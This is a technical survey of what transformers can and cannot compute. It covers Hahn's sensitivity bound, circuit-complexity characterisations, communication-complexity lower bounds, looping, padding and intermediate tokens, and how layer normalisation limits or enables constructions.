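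Layer normalisation has been the most persistent omission from these theorems. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) replaces laborious constructions like Yun and colleagues' with general conditions that cover many kinds of attention, but it leaves normalisation for future work. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) keeps a network's internal weights fixed and encodes the weights of a target transformer in the embedding matrix. This reproduces the target exactly for networks with residual connections and gated feed-forward layers, but not for those with layer normalisation, because placing the target's vectors in a space of a different dimension changes their mean and variance.

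*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) copies a small transformer into a larger one, where the spare layers should do nothing. Setting their attention and feed-forward weights to zero isn't enough in a post-norm transformer, because each layer still normalises the residual stream, so the paper leaves normalisation out. Svete and colleagues also omit it from most of their constructions, but they cite a small modification from earlier work that stops normalisation from affecting the computation. Brösamle and Eckstein say that the same argument works for theirs.

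## Proofs of what a fixed transformer cannot compute

Researchers have three main ways to prove that no choice of weights makes a transformer compute a given function. They bound how much one token can affect the output, simulate the transformer with a type of circuit that has known limits, or count the bits that an attention layer can carry from one part of the input to another. Each method needs assumptions. Most of the theorems describe what happens as the input length goes to infinity, but the constants in the proofs can often show whether a limit matters at lengths used in practice.

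### The influence of a single token

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one token of a long input has little effect on the output of a softmax transformer. In an input of $n$ tokens, changing any one token except the last moves the final vector at the last position by at most $C/n$, where $C$ depends on the weights and the number of layers.

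The proof assumes that the layers and weights stay the same at every input length, and that the token embeddings and position codes are bounded. It also assumes that the feed-forward layers are Lipschitz, meaning that changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by at most $K\delta$ for some fixed $K$. ReLU layers have this property.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Changing the token at position $i$ changes only the vector at position $i$ before the first layer. Now suppose that, at the input to some layer, the vector at position $i$ has changed by a bounded amount and every other vector by at most order $1/n$. Because all vectors are bounded, all attention scores lie between some $-A$ and $A$, so position $i$ gets a weight of at most about $e^{2A}/n$. The change at position $i$ therefore changes the attention output at every other position by at most order $1/n$. The changes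 in the other vectors also contribute at most order $1/n$, since attention averages them, and the shifts in the attention weights add up to at most order $1/n$. The feed-forward layer multiplies these changes by at most a constant, so the same bounds hold at the input to the next layer.

This means that no transformer that satisfies the assumptions can keep a fixed margin on PARITY at every length. Flipping any single bit changes the right answer, so two strings that differ in one bit need outputs $z$ on opposite sides of zero. Those outputs are at most $c/n$ apart for some constant $c$, so both lie within $c/n$ of zero. As the strings get longer, the network's probability for the right answer approaches one half, and its cross-entropy approaches 1 bit, the same as random guessing.

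Hahn proved a similar result for language models predicting strings of correctly nested round and square brackets. The type of the next closing bracket depends on one earlier opening bracket. On long strings, changing that opening bracket has too little effect on the prediction, so the model does little better than chance at choosing between ")" and "]".

None of this prevents $z$ from being on the correct side of zero. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down a two-layer transformer that decides PARITY correctly at every length. It has nine coordinates and two heads per layer. A special token at position 0 collects the answer, $n$ counts that token too, and the position code contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. For a string with $k$ ones, the network works as follows:

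1. A head in layer 1 averages over all positions, which gives $k/n$. It also averages the marker of the special token, which gives $1/n$.
2. The feed-forward layer computes $\frac1n\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)\big)$ at each position $i$. The result is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else, so the network has marked the position whose number equals the count.
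3. In layer 2, one head at the special token favours odd positions and another favours even positions. Subtracting the second head's output from the first's gives a positive number if the marked position is odd and a negative number if it is even.

When $n$ is even, the output is

$$z=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c>0$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. When $n$ is odd, the formula is messier but the sign is still right. With $c=1$, a string of five bits with three ones gives $z=0.042$ and a probability of 0.511. For 999 bits, the probability differs from one half by only about 0.0000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it made no mistakes.

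Rounding turns low confidence into errors. In half precision, positive numbers below about $3\times10^{-8}$ become zero, so this $z$ rounds to zero at around 7,000 tokens.

A designer can also get around the bound by breaking one of its assumptions. Layer normalisation with $\varepsilon=0$ isn't Lipschitz and can enlarge an arbitrarily small difference, as the next section explains. Another way is to let the attention scores grow with the length. Chiang and Cholak show this with FIRST, the task of checking whether a string begins with a 1. The sensitivity bound applies here as well, because changing the first bit changes the answer. A head that gives the first position a fixed score advantage $c$ produces

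$$|z|=\frac12\cdot\frac{e^c}{e^c+n-1},$$

which shrinks towards zero. If the network multiplies its scores by $\log n$, then with $c=1$ the output becomes $\frac12\cdot\frac{n}{2n-1}$, which is always above $\frac14$.

The constant in Hahn's theorem is too large to say anything about practical lengths. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the proof bounds the change by

$$\frac{H^L\,C^{2L}D}{n},\qquad C=2\,(1+e^{2A}+K),$$

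where $D$ is the size of the change in the token's embedding. With two layers, one head, $K=1$ and scores no larger than 1, this is about $124{,}000\,D/n$. If the scores can reach 5, it is about $4\times10^{18}\,D/n$.

However, the dilution of attention that the theorem describes does occur in ordinary training. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on FIRST with 10-bit strings, and the networks did little better than guessing when tested on 1,000-bit strings. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed this. In an English-to-Vietnamese translation model trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens, the same change raised the BLEU score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4. BLEU is a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

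### Simulating a transformer with a shallow circuit

For unique-hard attention, Hahn proved a limit on accuracy and not just on confidence. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that they attract all the attention. If a head attends to the leftmost 1, for example, fixing the first bit to 1 makes the head return position 1 whatever the other bits are. Hahn shows how to do something similar for every head at every position, one layer at a time. Most of the bits remain free, but the output depends on only a bounded number of them. On a long enough string, some free bit has no effect on the output, so the network gets PARITY wrong. The same argument rules out checking nested brackets.

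This bound also applies only to very long inputs. If each vector entering a layer depends on $c$ input bits, the proof guarantees only that each vector leaving it depends on at most $c\,(2^ckH+1)$ bits, where $k$ is a constant. Even with $k=H=1$, which is smaller than the proof allows, this limit grows from 1 bit before the first layer to 3 after one layer, 27 after two, and 3.6 billion after three.

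Hahn took the idea of fixing inputs from the theory of Boolean circuits, and later work related transformers to circuits directly. A circuit passes $n$ input bits through layers of gates, and its depth is the number of layers. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1.

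To show that a type of transformer stays inside one of these classes, a researcher builds a small circuit for each step of a layer and joins the circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the result has constant depth. Unique-hard attention only has to find the highest score, for which AND, OR and NOT gates are enough. Softmax and average-hard attention have to add up $n$ numbers. If the numbers have about $\log n$ bits each, this takes majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the resulting bounds:

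| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | Stays within | Exact characterisation in a special case |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard attention, any precision | AC0 | star-free languages (causal masking, no position codes) |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, constant precision | AC0 | a two-variable logic (causal masking, no position codes); all of AC0 (polynomial width) |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, precision of order $\log n$ | TC0 | all of TC0 (polynomial width) |

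The logical characterisations describe a language by a sentence about positions, such as "some position holds a 1 and a later one holds a 0". The star-free languages are those that first-order logic can define using only the order of positions and their symbols. Svete and colleagues cite a result that constant-precision attention is equivalent to a smaller logic, in which a sentence can use only two variables for positions. Saying that two ones are next to each other takes three variables, because it requires saying that no position lies between them. A constant-precision transformer without position codes therefore can't check at every length whether a string contains "11".

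Position codes help, but no constant-precision transformer of fixed depth can decide PARITY at every length, even if its width grows polynomially with the length. This follows from the AC0 bound without any unproved assumption, because Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that PARITY is outside AC0.

PARITY is in TC0. Let $k$ again be the number of ones. A circuit with majority gates can test in parallel whether $k\ge1$, $k\ge2$ and so on up to $k\ge n$. It then checks whether $k\ge t$ holds and $k\ge t+1$ fails for some odd $t$. TC0 also contains addition, multiplication and sorting, so the TC0 bound does not rule out any of these functions for a transformer with logarithmic precision.

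### Tracking a changing state

The best-known tasks that seem to lie outside TC0 involve keeping track of something that changes at each step. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, such as "swap the cups in places 2 and 5". A person can do this by updating the order after each swap, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers can make only a fixed number of updates.

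Barrington proved in 1989 that computing the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. This class contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows as $\log n$. NC1 contains TC0. If the two classes are different, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can track the five cups through lists of every length. The same limit applies to evaluating Boolean formulas. With only two cups, the task is PARITY, which is in TC0.

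Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but there seems to be no proof yet. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it was still an open question whether TC0 equals all of polynomial time. NC1 lies between the two, so a proof that NC1 differs from TC0 would have settled that question.

AI systems have since solved many famous problems in complexity theory, so the answer could change quickly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science released by 7 October. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, covers further proofs up to 25 November, including the exponent of matrix multiplication and a separation of two algebraic complexity classes. Neither source includes a result on TC0 versus NC1.

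Hahn pointed out that, conversely, a proof that softmax transformers can't evaluate Boolean formulas would separate TC0 from NC1. This is why his theorem for softmax attention limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies little about any particular length, because moderately deep transformers can track the cups through very long lists of swaps. They can do this by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. Each position starts with a one-hot code for its own swap, with 120 coordinates for the 120 possible orders of five cups. In the first layer, each position fetches the code one place back and combines it with its own, so it holds the effect of the last two swaps. The next layer fetches from two places back, the one after that from four, and the distance keeps doubling. After $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers, or 20 for a million swaps,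 the last position holds the effect of the whole list.

The weights come from recipes in earlier sections. Each layer needs an index lookup, in which a place before the start of the list returns the code for "no change". The feed-forward layer then needs a table with an entry for each of the $120\times120$ pairs of codes. If $a$ is a coordinate of the position's own code and $b$ is a coordinate of the code it fetched, the entry is

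$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-\tfrac54)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-\tfrac74).$$

This is exactly 1 if $a=1$ and $b\ge\frac34$, and exactly 0 if $a=0$ or $b\le\frac14$, so it also removes the softmax error. The table takes 28,800 hidden units, plus some to clear the old code. The TC0 bound doesn't rule out this network, because the number of layers grows with the length of the list.

### How many bits one attention layer can carry

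Communication arguments give limits on transformer size that hold at a specific input length. The input tokens are split between two people, Alice and Bob, and the limits come from how many bits Alice must send for Bob to work out the answer.

In a transformer with one attention layer, a head at the last position computes

$$\mathbf a=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{Alice}}e^{s_j}\mathbf v_j+\sum_{j\in\text{Bob}}e^{s_j}\mathbf v_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{Alice}}e^{s_j}+\sum_{j\in\text{Bob}}e^{s_j}}.$$

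Alice and Bob both know the last token, so Alice can calculate the scores and values for her own tokens. She sends Bob her two sums for each head, and Bob computes the rest, including the feed-forward layer. With $H$ heads, value vectors of $m$ coordinates, and $p$ bits per number, the message has $H(m+1)p$ bits.

Now suppose that, for any two different sets of tokens Alice might hold, Bob could hold tokens for which the right answers differ. Then Alice's message has to be different for every set of tokens she might hold, since otherwise Bob would sometimes give the same answer to two questions that need different ones. With $2^k$ possible sets, the message needs at least $k$ bits, so $H(m+1)p\ge k$. This argument allows any position codes and a feed-forward layer of any size. It works for several tasks:

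| Task | Alice's tokens | Bob's tokens | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | $k$ bits, one in every second place | a "?" before one bit and a "#" before each of the others | $k$ |
| Nested brackets | $k$ opening brackets, round or square | a closing bracket after each of them | $k$ |
| Triple matching | $k$ numbers that encode $k$ bits | $k$ numbers, one of which tests a chosen bit | $k$ |
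| Function composition | the $n$ values of a function $f$ | the $n$ values of a function $g$ | $n\log_2n$ |

For the induction head, the last token is "?", so the correct output is the bit that follows the earlier "?". Bob can put his "?" before any bit, so Alice's message must contain every bit. For the brackets, a string such as "()[]()" is correct only if each of Bob's closing brackets has the same type as the opening bracket before it. If two different lists of opening brackets led to the same message, Bob would accept a string with a mismatch. The limit therefore applies to the Dyck languages, the languages of correctly nested brackets, even when no bracket is inside another.

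Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky introduced triple matching in 2023. The tokens are whole numbers, and a position should output 1 if its number and two others in the sequence add up to a multiple of some $M$. To see why this needs a large layer, take the last token to be 1 and let $M$ be a multiple of 7 greater than $7k$. Alice writes $7i+2$ if her bit $i$ is 1, and otherwise writes 1. Bob tests bit $i$ by writing $M-7i-3$ once and 1 everywhere else. If Alice's bit is 1, then

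$$1+(7i+2)+(M-7i-3)=M.$$

No other combination works by accident, because the numbers leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7, and adding two of these remainders to 1 gives a multiple of 7 only if the two are 2 and 4. Matching pairs is much easier. A single head can do it, because each position can look up the one number that would complete the sum.

Function composition means finding $f(g(x))$ when the input lists all the values of both functions and ends with $x$. Answering "Who is the mother of Ann's teacher?" is a similar task, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single attention layer cannot do this for all functions on $n$ items if the layer is too small relative to $n$. In the proof, Alice knows $f$ and sends one message to Bob, who knows $g$ and $x$. Since $g(x)$ can be any item, Alice's message must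 let Bob find every value of $f$. There are $n^n$ possible functions, so the message needs at least $n \log_2 n$ bits, and a small layer cannot carry that much information. They also showed that a layer that is much too small gets a sizeable share of random questions wrong.

These limits apply at realistic lengths. A single layer with 64 heads, 128 coordinates per value and 16 bits per number can carry 132,096 bits. It must fail on some inputs to the first three tasks once those inputs have more than about 264,000 tokens, and on some inputs to function composition once each function has about 10,000 values, or 20,000 tokens in all. Yang and colleagues note that sequence lengths now run into the millions.

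A second layer removes most of these difficulties, and large language models have dozens of layers. The two-layer induction head in an earlier section needed only 23 coordinates, with numbers whose length grows as $\log N$. For brackets without nesting, layer 1 can fetch the previous bracket and layer 2 can average the mismatches. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a two-layer network for brackets nested to any depth. Its first layer computes each bracket's nesting depth, and its second layer attends to an earlier bracket at the matching depth. The network relies on layer normalisation to avoid Hahn's sensitivity bound. Triple matching may be an exception. Sanford and colleagues conjectured that even with several layers, a transformer needs some measure of its size to grow as a power of the input length to solve it.

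The counting argument doesn't extend to two layers. After the first layer, every position holds a mixture of Alice's and Bob's tokens, so Alice would have to send a message for each of the $n$ positions, which takes more communication than sending her whole input.

Chen, Peng and Wu avoided this problem in 2024 for decoders, which use causal masking. They proved that, for any fixed $L$, a decoder with $L$ layers can't compose $L$ functions in sequence unless its size grows as a power of the input length. With $L+1$ layers, an exponentially smaller decoder is enough. The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits. But the exponent in the bound becomes tiny as $L$ grows, so the theorem doesn't limit models with many layers at practical input lengths.

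Their proof depends on causal masking to prevent a token from looking up functions that come later in the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that similar bounds for encoders, where every position can attend to every other, would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits and be a breakthrough.

### More depth, loops, padding and intermediate tokens

Every theorem so far holds something fixed, usually the number of layers. A designer can add computation by giving the network more layers, running the same layers repeatedly (a looped transformer), adding blank padding tokens after the input, or letting the network write intermediate tokens and read them back.

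The network for the five cups is easy to convert into a looped transformer. Each layer performs the same operation as the previous one at twice the distance, so one set of weights is enough if the residual stream stores the distance and each round doubles it. A million swaps then take 20 rounds.

Padding gives the network more positions to work in parallel. Attention compares pairs of positions, so the work done by a fixed number of layers grows only as the square of the number of tokens. Triple matching appears to need more than that, but it becomes easy with one padding token for each pair of positions. Each padding token retrieves its two numbers, and the feed-forward layer adds them modulo $M$. In the next layer, each original position searches for a padding token whose result completes its sum. But an input of 1,000 numbers then needs a million padding tokens.

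For padded transformers, Svete and colleagues proved exact equivalences with circuit classes. Write AC$^d$ and TC$^d$ for the classes like AC0 and TC0 in which the depth of the circuit can grow as $(\log N)^d$. Combined with the results on intermediate tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, the picture is:

| Added to a fixed set of layers | Constant precision | Precision of order $\log N$ |
|---|---|---|
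| Polynomially many padding tokens | exactly AC0 | exactly TC0 |
| Padding and about $\log N$ loops | exactly AC1 | exactly TC1 |
| Padding and about $(\log N)^d$ loops | exactly AC$^d$ | exactly TC$^d$ |
| About $\log N$ intermediate tokens | within AC0 | within TC0 |
| About $N$ intermediate tokens | | all linear-time functions, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomially many intermediate tokens | | exactly polynomial time |

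The padding results hold for both softmax and average-hard attention, provided a simple procedure can write down the network for each length. The last two rows are for average-hard attention.

A transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even when its input is padded with polynomially many blank tokens. If TC0 and NC1 are different, it therefore can't track five cups through lists of swaps of every length. Looping its layers about $\log N$ times makes this possible, even with constant precision, because AC1 contains NC1. The loops also let the transformer determine whether two points in a graph are connected. Each loop doubles the length of the paths it can detect, so 1,000 points take about 10 loops.

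Svete and colleagues also found that once a model has padding, increasing its width or precision adds power only up to a point. The number of bits at each position, which is the width times the precision, has to grow at least as fast as $\log N$ so that the positions can all have different codes. Extra width beyond that adds no power. Raising the precision from constant to logarithmic moves the model from AC$^d$ to TC$^d$, but raising it further adds no power. Increasing the depth continues to add power, and using separate layers in place of loops gives the same power with more parameters. Svete and colleagues suggest that a designer who can use $(\log N)^d$ sequential steps should use a factor of $\log N$ for precision and the remaining factor of $(\log N)^{d-1}$ for loops.

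The proof that looped transformers reach these classes shows that a transformer can evaluate a circuit it receives as part of its input. In each round, the transformer finds the gates whose inputs are ready, computes their outputs and passes the results on. With constant precision, the construction also needs the position codes to supply the results of operations, such as division, that the network can't perform.

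The amount of padding each problem needs is unknown. The general construction uses roughly one token per gate, so a circuit with $N^3$ gates takes about $N^3$ tokens. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding can't solve every problem in AC0 or TC0 if the number of bits per position grows only as $\log N$. The conjecture assumes that larger polynomial sizes make these circuits more powerful, which nobody has proved for TC0.

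A transformer can overcome the limit on sequential steps by writing enough intermediate tokens. With logarithmic precision and only about $\log N$ intermediate tokens, it is still inside TC0. With one token per swap, it can track the cups by writing down their order after each swap, since each new order depends only on the previous order and the current swap. A million swaps then take a million tokens, compared with 20 rounds of a looped transformer. Function composition needs only one intermediate token. If each input token holds both an argument and its value, a one-layer transformer can look up $g(x)$, write it down, and then use it to look up $f(g(x))$.

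PARITY becomes easy in the same way. The transformer writes the parity of the bits read so far, so each new token depends on only two earlier ones. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argues that this drop in sensitivity can explain why transformers learn PARITY easily when they can write intermediate results, although they struggle to learn it in a single pass.

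## Layer normalisation: what it erases and what it makes possible

Most of the networks described so far leave out layer normalisation, although practical transformers almost always have it. Adding it to finished weights usually changes the function the network computes, because normalisation discards the size of a vector. It can also enlarge tiny differences, and with $\varepsilon=0$ it can enlarge them enough to keep a fixed margin on PARITY at every length, which Hahn's sensitivity bound would otherwise rule out.

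### What one sublayer cannot do

Start with $\varepsilon=0$, every gain at 1 and every bias at 0. Multiplying a vector $\mathbf x$ by a positive number $a$ and adding $b$ to each coordinate changes the mean to $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation to $a\sigma$. The normalised vector stays the same:

$$\mathrm{LN}(a\mathbf x+b\mathbf 1)=\frac{a\mathbf x+b\mathbf 1-(a\mu+b)\mathbf 1}{a\sigma}=\frac{\mathbf x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sigma}=\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf x).$$

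For example, $(1,2,3)$ and $(5,7,9)$ both become $(-1.22,0,1.22)$. Other gains and biases don't help, because they act after the two vectors have become equal.

A pre-norm sublayer computes $g(\mathbf x)=\mathbf x+f(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf x))$. Since $\mathrm{LN}$ gives the same output for $\mathbf x$ and $a\mathbf x+b\mathbf 1$ when $a>0$, the sublayer must add the same vector to both. It therefore can't cancel the residual connection, which would require adding $-\mathbf x$ to $\mathbf x$ but $-2\mathbf x$ to $2\mathbf x$. For the same reason, it can't double its input or copy a number from one coordinate to another. It can add a constant vector. If the stream is $(u,-u)$ with $u\neq0$, the normalised vector is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, so the sublayer can also add exactly $1$ or $-1$ depending on the sign of $u$, which a layer without normalisation can't do.

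A pre-norm sublayer can also add only a bounded amount to the residual stream. A normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$, or less if $\varepsilon>0$, and a continuous sublayer function $f$ is bounded on such vectors. A given transformer, however many layers it has, therefore moves the stream by at most a fixed amount, so no weights can cancel a coordinate that may hold any real number, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

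### How much of the size survives

The invariance argument compares a vector with rescaled copies of itself, so it loses its force if those copies never occur. One way to ensure this is to reserve a coordinate that always holds 1. A positive $\varepsilon$ also breaks the invariance. Here is the first normalised coordinate in both cases:

$$(u,-u)\text{ with }\varepsilon>0:\;\; \frac{u}{\sqrt{u^2+\varepsilon}},\qquad\qquad (u,1,-u,-1)\text{ with }\varepsilon=0:\;\; s=\frac{\sqrt2\,u}{\sqrt{u^2+1}}.$$

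Both expressions increase with $u$, so different values of $u$ still give different results. But $\varepsilon$ alone preserves very little of the difference. With the common setting $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the values $u=1$ and $u=2$ become 0.999995 and 0.99999875, and half precision rounds both to 1.

The constant coordinate works better. For $u=0,1,2,3$, it gives $s=0$, 1, 1.265 and 1.342, and a ReLU layer can join these points with straight lines:

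$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+2.775\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+9.258\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.265).$$

With unrounded coefficients this is exact at all four values. Flipping the signs makes the layer cancel $u$ in the residual stream. The same method works for any finite set of values, but not for an interval. At $u=1.5$, for instance, the formula gives 1.67. More units would reduce the error without removing it. Between two bends, the layer's output has the form $(Au+B)/\sqrt{u^2+1}+C$. Setting this equal to $u$ and squaring gives

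$$(Au+B)^2=(u-C)^2(u^2+1),$$

which has at most four solutions.

Large values are also hard to recover. Near $u=1{,}000$, the lines need a slope of about $7\times10^8$, which multiplies any rounding error in $s$ by the same factor. If other coordinates vary too, they change the standard deviation, so $s$ no longer depends on $u$ alone.

### Outputs under post-norm

In a post-norm transformer, each sublayer computes $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf x+f(\mathbf x))$. Since $f$ receives $\mathbf x$ itself, the recipe for cancelling the residual works as before. But the normalisation that follows restricts every output to mean 0 and length $\sqrt d$ when $\varepsilon=0$. With two coordinates, only two outputs are possible, and with three, the outputs lie on a circle. In general they lie on a sphere, which the gains and biases can stretch and shift, but the outputs remain bounded.

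A post-norm sublayer therefore can't return an arbitrary real vector unchanged. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, prove that no normalised coordinate exceeds $\sqrt d$ in size. With 512 coordinates and gains of 1, every normalised coordinate is below 23 in size. The quadratic lookup needs the code $j^2$, which it can use only in the first attention sublayer, before any normalisation. Later layers can store a large number only as a ratio between coordinates.

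### Weights that work despite normalisation

Storing every number together with its negative removes the effect of subtracting the mean. The vector $(\mathbf x,-\mathbf x)$ has mean 0, so normalisation only multiplies it by some positive number. Chiang and Cholak convert an existing network by doubling the width and replacing its matrices with

$$\bar W_Q=\begin{bmatrix}W_Q&0\end{bmatrix},\quad \bar W_K=\begin{bmatrix}W_K&0\end{bmatrix},\quad \bar W_V=\begin{bmatrix}W_V&0\\-W_V&0\end{bmatrix},\quad \bar W_1=\begin{bmatrix}W_1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad \bar W_2=\begin{bmatrix}W_2\\-W_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

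Each sublayer reads the first half of the stream and writes its result to both halves with opposite signs. RMSNorm, which many pretrained models use, doesn't subtract the mean, so it doesn't need the second half.

The remaining scale factor is often harmless. A ReLU layer without biases satisfies $\mathrm{ff}(c\mathbf x)=c\,\mathrm{ff}(\mathbf x)$ for positive $c$, so the sign of the final output stays the same. A designer who needs a bias can use a constant coordinate instead, which is scaled by the same factor. For a threshold $t$, the layer then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(cu-ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-t)$. In attention, however, the factor can differ between positions and change which key has the highest score.

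For discrete data, a designer can remove the effect of normalisation by using codes with a constant mean and variance. Chiang and colleagues store "true" as $(1,0)$ and "false" as $(0,1)$. If the whole stream consists of such pairs, its mean is always $\tfrac12$ and its variance $\tfrac14$. Setting every gain to $\sqrt{\tfrac14+\varepsilon}$ and every bias to $\tfrac12$ then gives $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf x)=\mathbf x$ exactly, even with a positive $\varepsilon$.

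*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) does the same for streams that contain only 0, 1 and $-1$. It replaces each value with four coordinates:

$$0\to(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad 1\to(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad -1\to(-1,-1,1,1).$$

Half the sum of the first two coordinates is the original value, so a weight matrix can read the code directly. Every vector now has mean 0 and variance 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged and never merges two different vectors. A pre-norm sublayer therefore receives an exact copy of the stream and can cancel the residual.

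These codes must hold after every sublayer, which rules out averaging heads, since an average can be any of many fractions. Chiang and colleagues therefore switch to mirrored pairs, storing a count $x$ as $(x/n,-x/n)$. A comparison that holds produces $(\delta,-\delta)$ with $\delta>0$, and one that fails produces $(-\delta,\delta)$. Minimum and maximum compute "and" and "or" correctly whatever the size of $\delta$, so normalisation can rescale the pairs without changing the result.

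The remaining workaround changes the architecture. The projected pre-norm of Merrill and Sabharwal inserts a matrix $W_N$ before normalisation, so that the sublayer computes

$$\mathbf x+f(\mathrm{LN}(W_N\mathbf x)).$$

If $W_N$ is diagonal and contains only ones and zeros, normalisation acts only on the coordinates it selects. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) uses this form and calls it masked pre-norm. Ordinary gains can't do this, because they are applied after every coordinate has contributed to the variance. Merrill and Sabharwal also let a sublayer normalise $k$ different selections and join the results, and $k+1$ layers of projected pre-norm can simulate this. Standard transformers have no $W_N$, so a proof that relies on it doesn't automatically apply to them.

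### Looking up a number by its direction

With selected coordinates, a designer can put the scale invariance to use. Merrill and Sabharwal do this in their Turing-machine simulation, with a code they call the layer-norm hash. With $\varepsilon=0$, it is

$$\mathrm{lh}(x)=\mathrm{LN}(x,1,-x,-1)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2+1}}\,(x,1,-x,-1).$$

A head that has computed $x/i$ and $1/i$ can use them in place of $x$ and 1 and get the same vector after normalisation. For example, three ones among five tokens give the fractions 0.6 and 0.2, while three ones among 50 tokens give 0.06 and 0.02. With their negatives appended, both pairs normalise to $(1.342,0.447,-1.342,-0.447)$.

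This gives an index lookup with only nine coordinates. If the stream holds $(\mathrm{lh}(q),\mathrm{lh}(i),v_i)$, the matrices are the same as for one-hot codes:

$$W_Q=\begin{bmatrix}I&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{bmatrix}0&I&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The score is 4 when $j=q$ and lower everywhere else. Hard attention therefore returns exactly $v_q$, but softmax has great difficulty because the gaps are so small. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, give a lower bound on the gap for whole numbers up to $T$. With the scores divided by 4, it is

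$$\frac{1}{4(T^2+1)^2}.$$

For $T=1{,}000$, this is $2.5\times10^{-13}$, and the actual gap between 1,000 and 999 is about twice as large. By the rule from the section on attention, softmax would need a multiplier of about $2\times10^{13}$. The quadratic lookup has a gap of 1, but needs entries as large as a million for the same range.

A designer can also do arithmetic on the hash without recovering the number. Suppose $\mathrm{lh}(x)=(s_1,s_2,-s_1,-s_2)$. Swapping $s_1$ and $s_2$ gives the hash of $1/x$ for positive $x$, and Li and colleagues prove that

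$$\mathrm{lh}(ax+b)=\mathrm{LN}(as_1+bs_2,\;s_2,\;-as_1-bs_2,\;-s_2).$$

Turning 3 into $2\cdot3+1$, for instance, changes the first two coordinates from $(1.342,0.447)$ to $(3.130,0.447)$. Their ratio is now 7, and normalisation restores the vector's length.

Li and colleagues use such hashes to simulate a word RAM, an idealised computer that can read any memory cell in one step. A Turing machine can be slower because its head has to travel to the cell. Sorting $n$ items takes order $n\log n$ steps on a word RAM, but at least order $n^2/\log n$ on a Turing machine with a single tape. For programs made of simple instructions, their transformers take order $\log n$ intermediate steps per instruction, or order $(\log n)^2$ if the program multiplies or divides, as long as the program's running time is polynomial in $n$. The constructions that use the hash need either a recurrent layer or intermediate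 steps that are vectors instead of tokens.

The hash depends on $\varepsilon=0$. Suppose a head looks for cell 3 and compares the keys for cells 3 and 4, both computed near position 1,000. The inputs to normalisation are about 0.001 in size, so $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ is no longer negligible beside their variance. It shrinks the key for cell 3 to 58 per cent of its proper length and the key for cell 4 to 68 per cent. The keys point in almost the same direction, so the longer one, for cell 4, gets the higher score and the head returns the wrong value.

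### Keys on a sphere

Normalisation also affects which tokens attention can select. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, describe it as a projection followed by a scaling. Subtracting the mean projects every vector onto the hyperplane orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$, and dividing by the standard deviation puts the results on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$.

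To see why the sphere helps, suppose three keys are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A positive query scores 3 highest and a negative query scores 1 highest, so no query can select 2. The same is true in any dimension for a key strictly inside the convex hull of the other keys. The quadratic lookup avoids this problem by placing positions on a parabola. A sphere also avoids it, because no key on a sphere lies inside the convex hull of the others, and a query equal to a key scores that key highest. But layer normalisation makes keys identical if they differ only by a positive factor and a shift, so no query can choose between them.

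Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer, eight-coordinate language model on Wikipedia. Without the scaling step, between 32 and 51 per cent of the keys in each layer were impossible to select. With it, every key could be selected, and the model had lower training and test loss.

The projection allows a head to attend equally to all tokens by using a query that is a multiple of $\mathbf 1$, since every normalised key is orthogonal to it. Setting $W_Q=0$ does the same, so the projection adds no new ability, but it can make training easier. Brody and colleagues trained one-layer networks to find the most frequent token in a sequence, and those without the projection took three times as many steps. They report that both effects are less evident in larger models, so the results are probably weak evidence about large language models.

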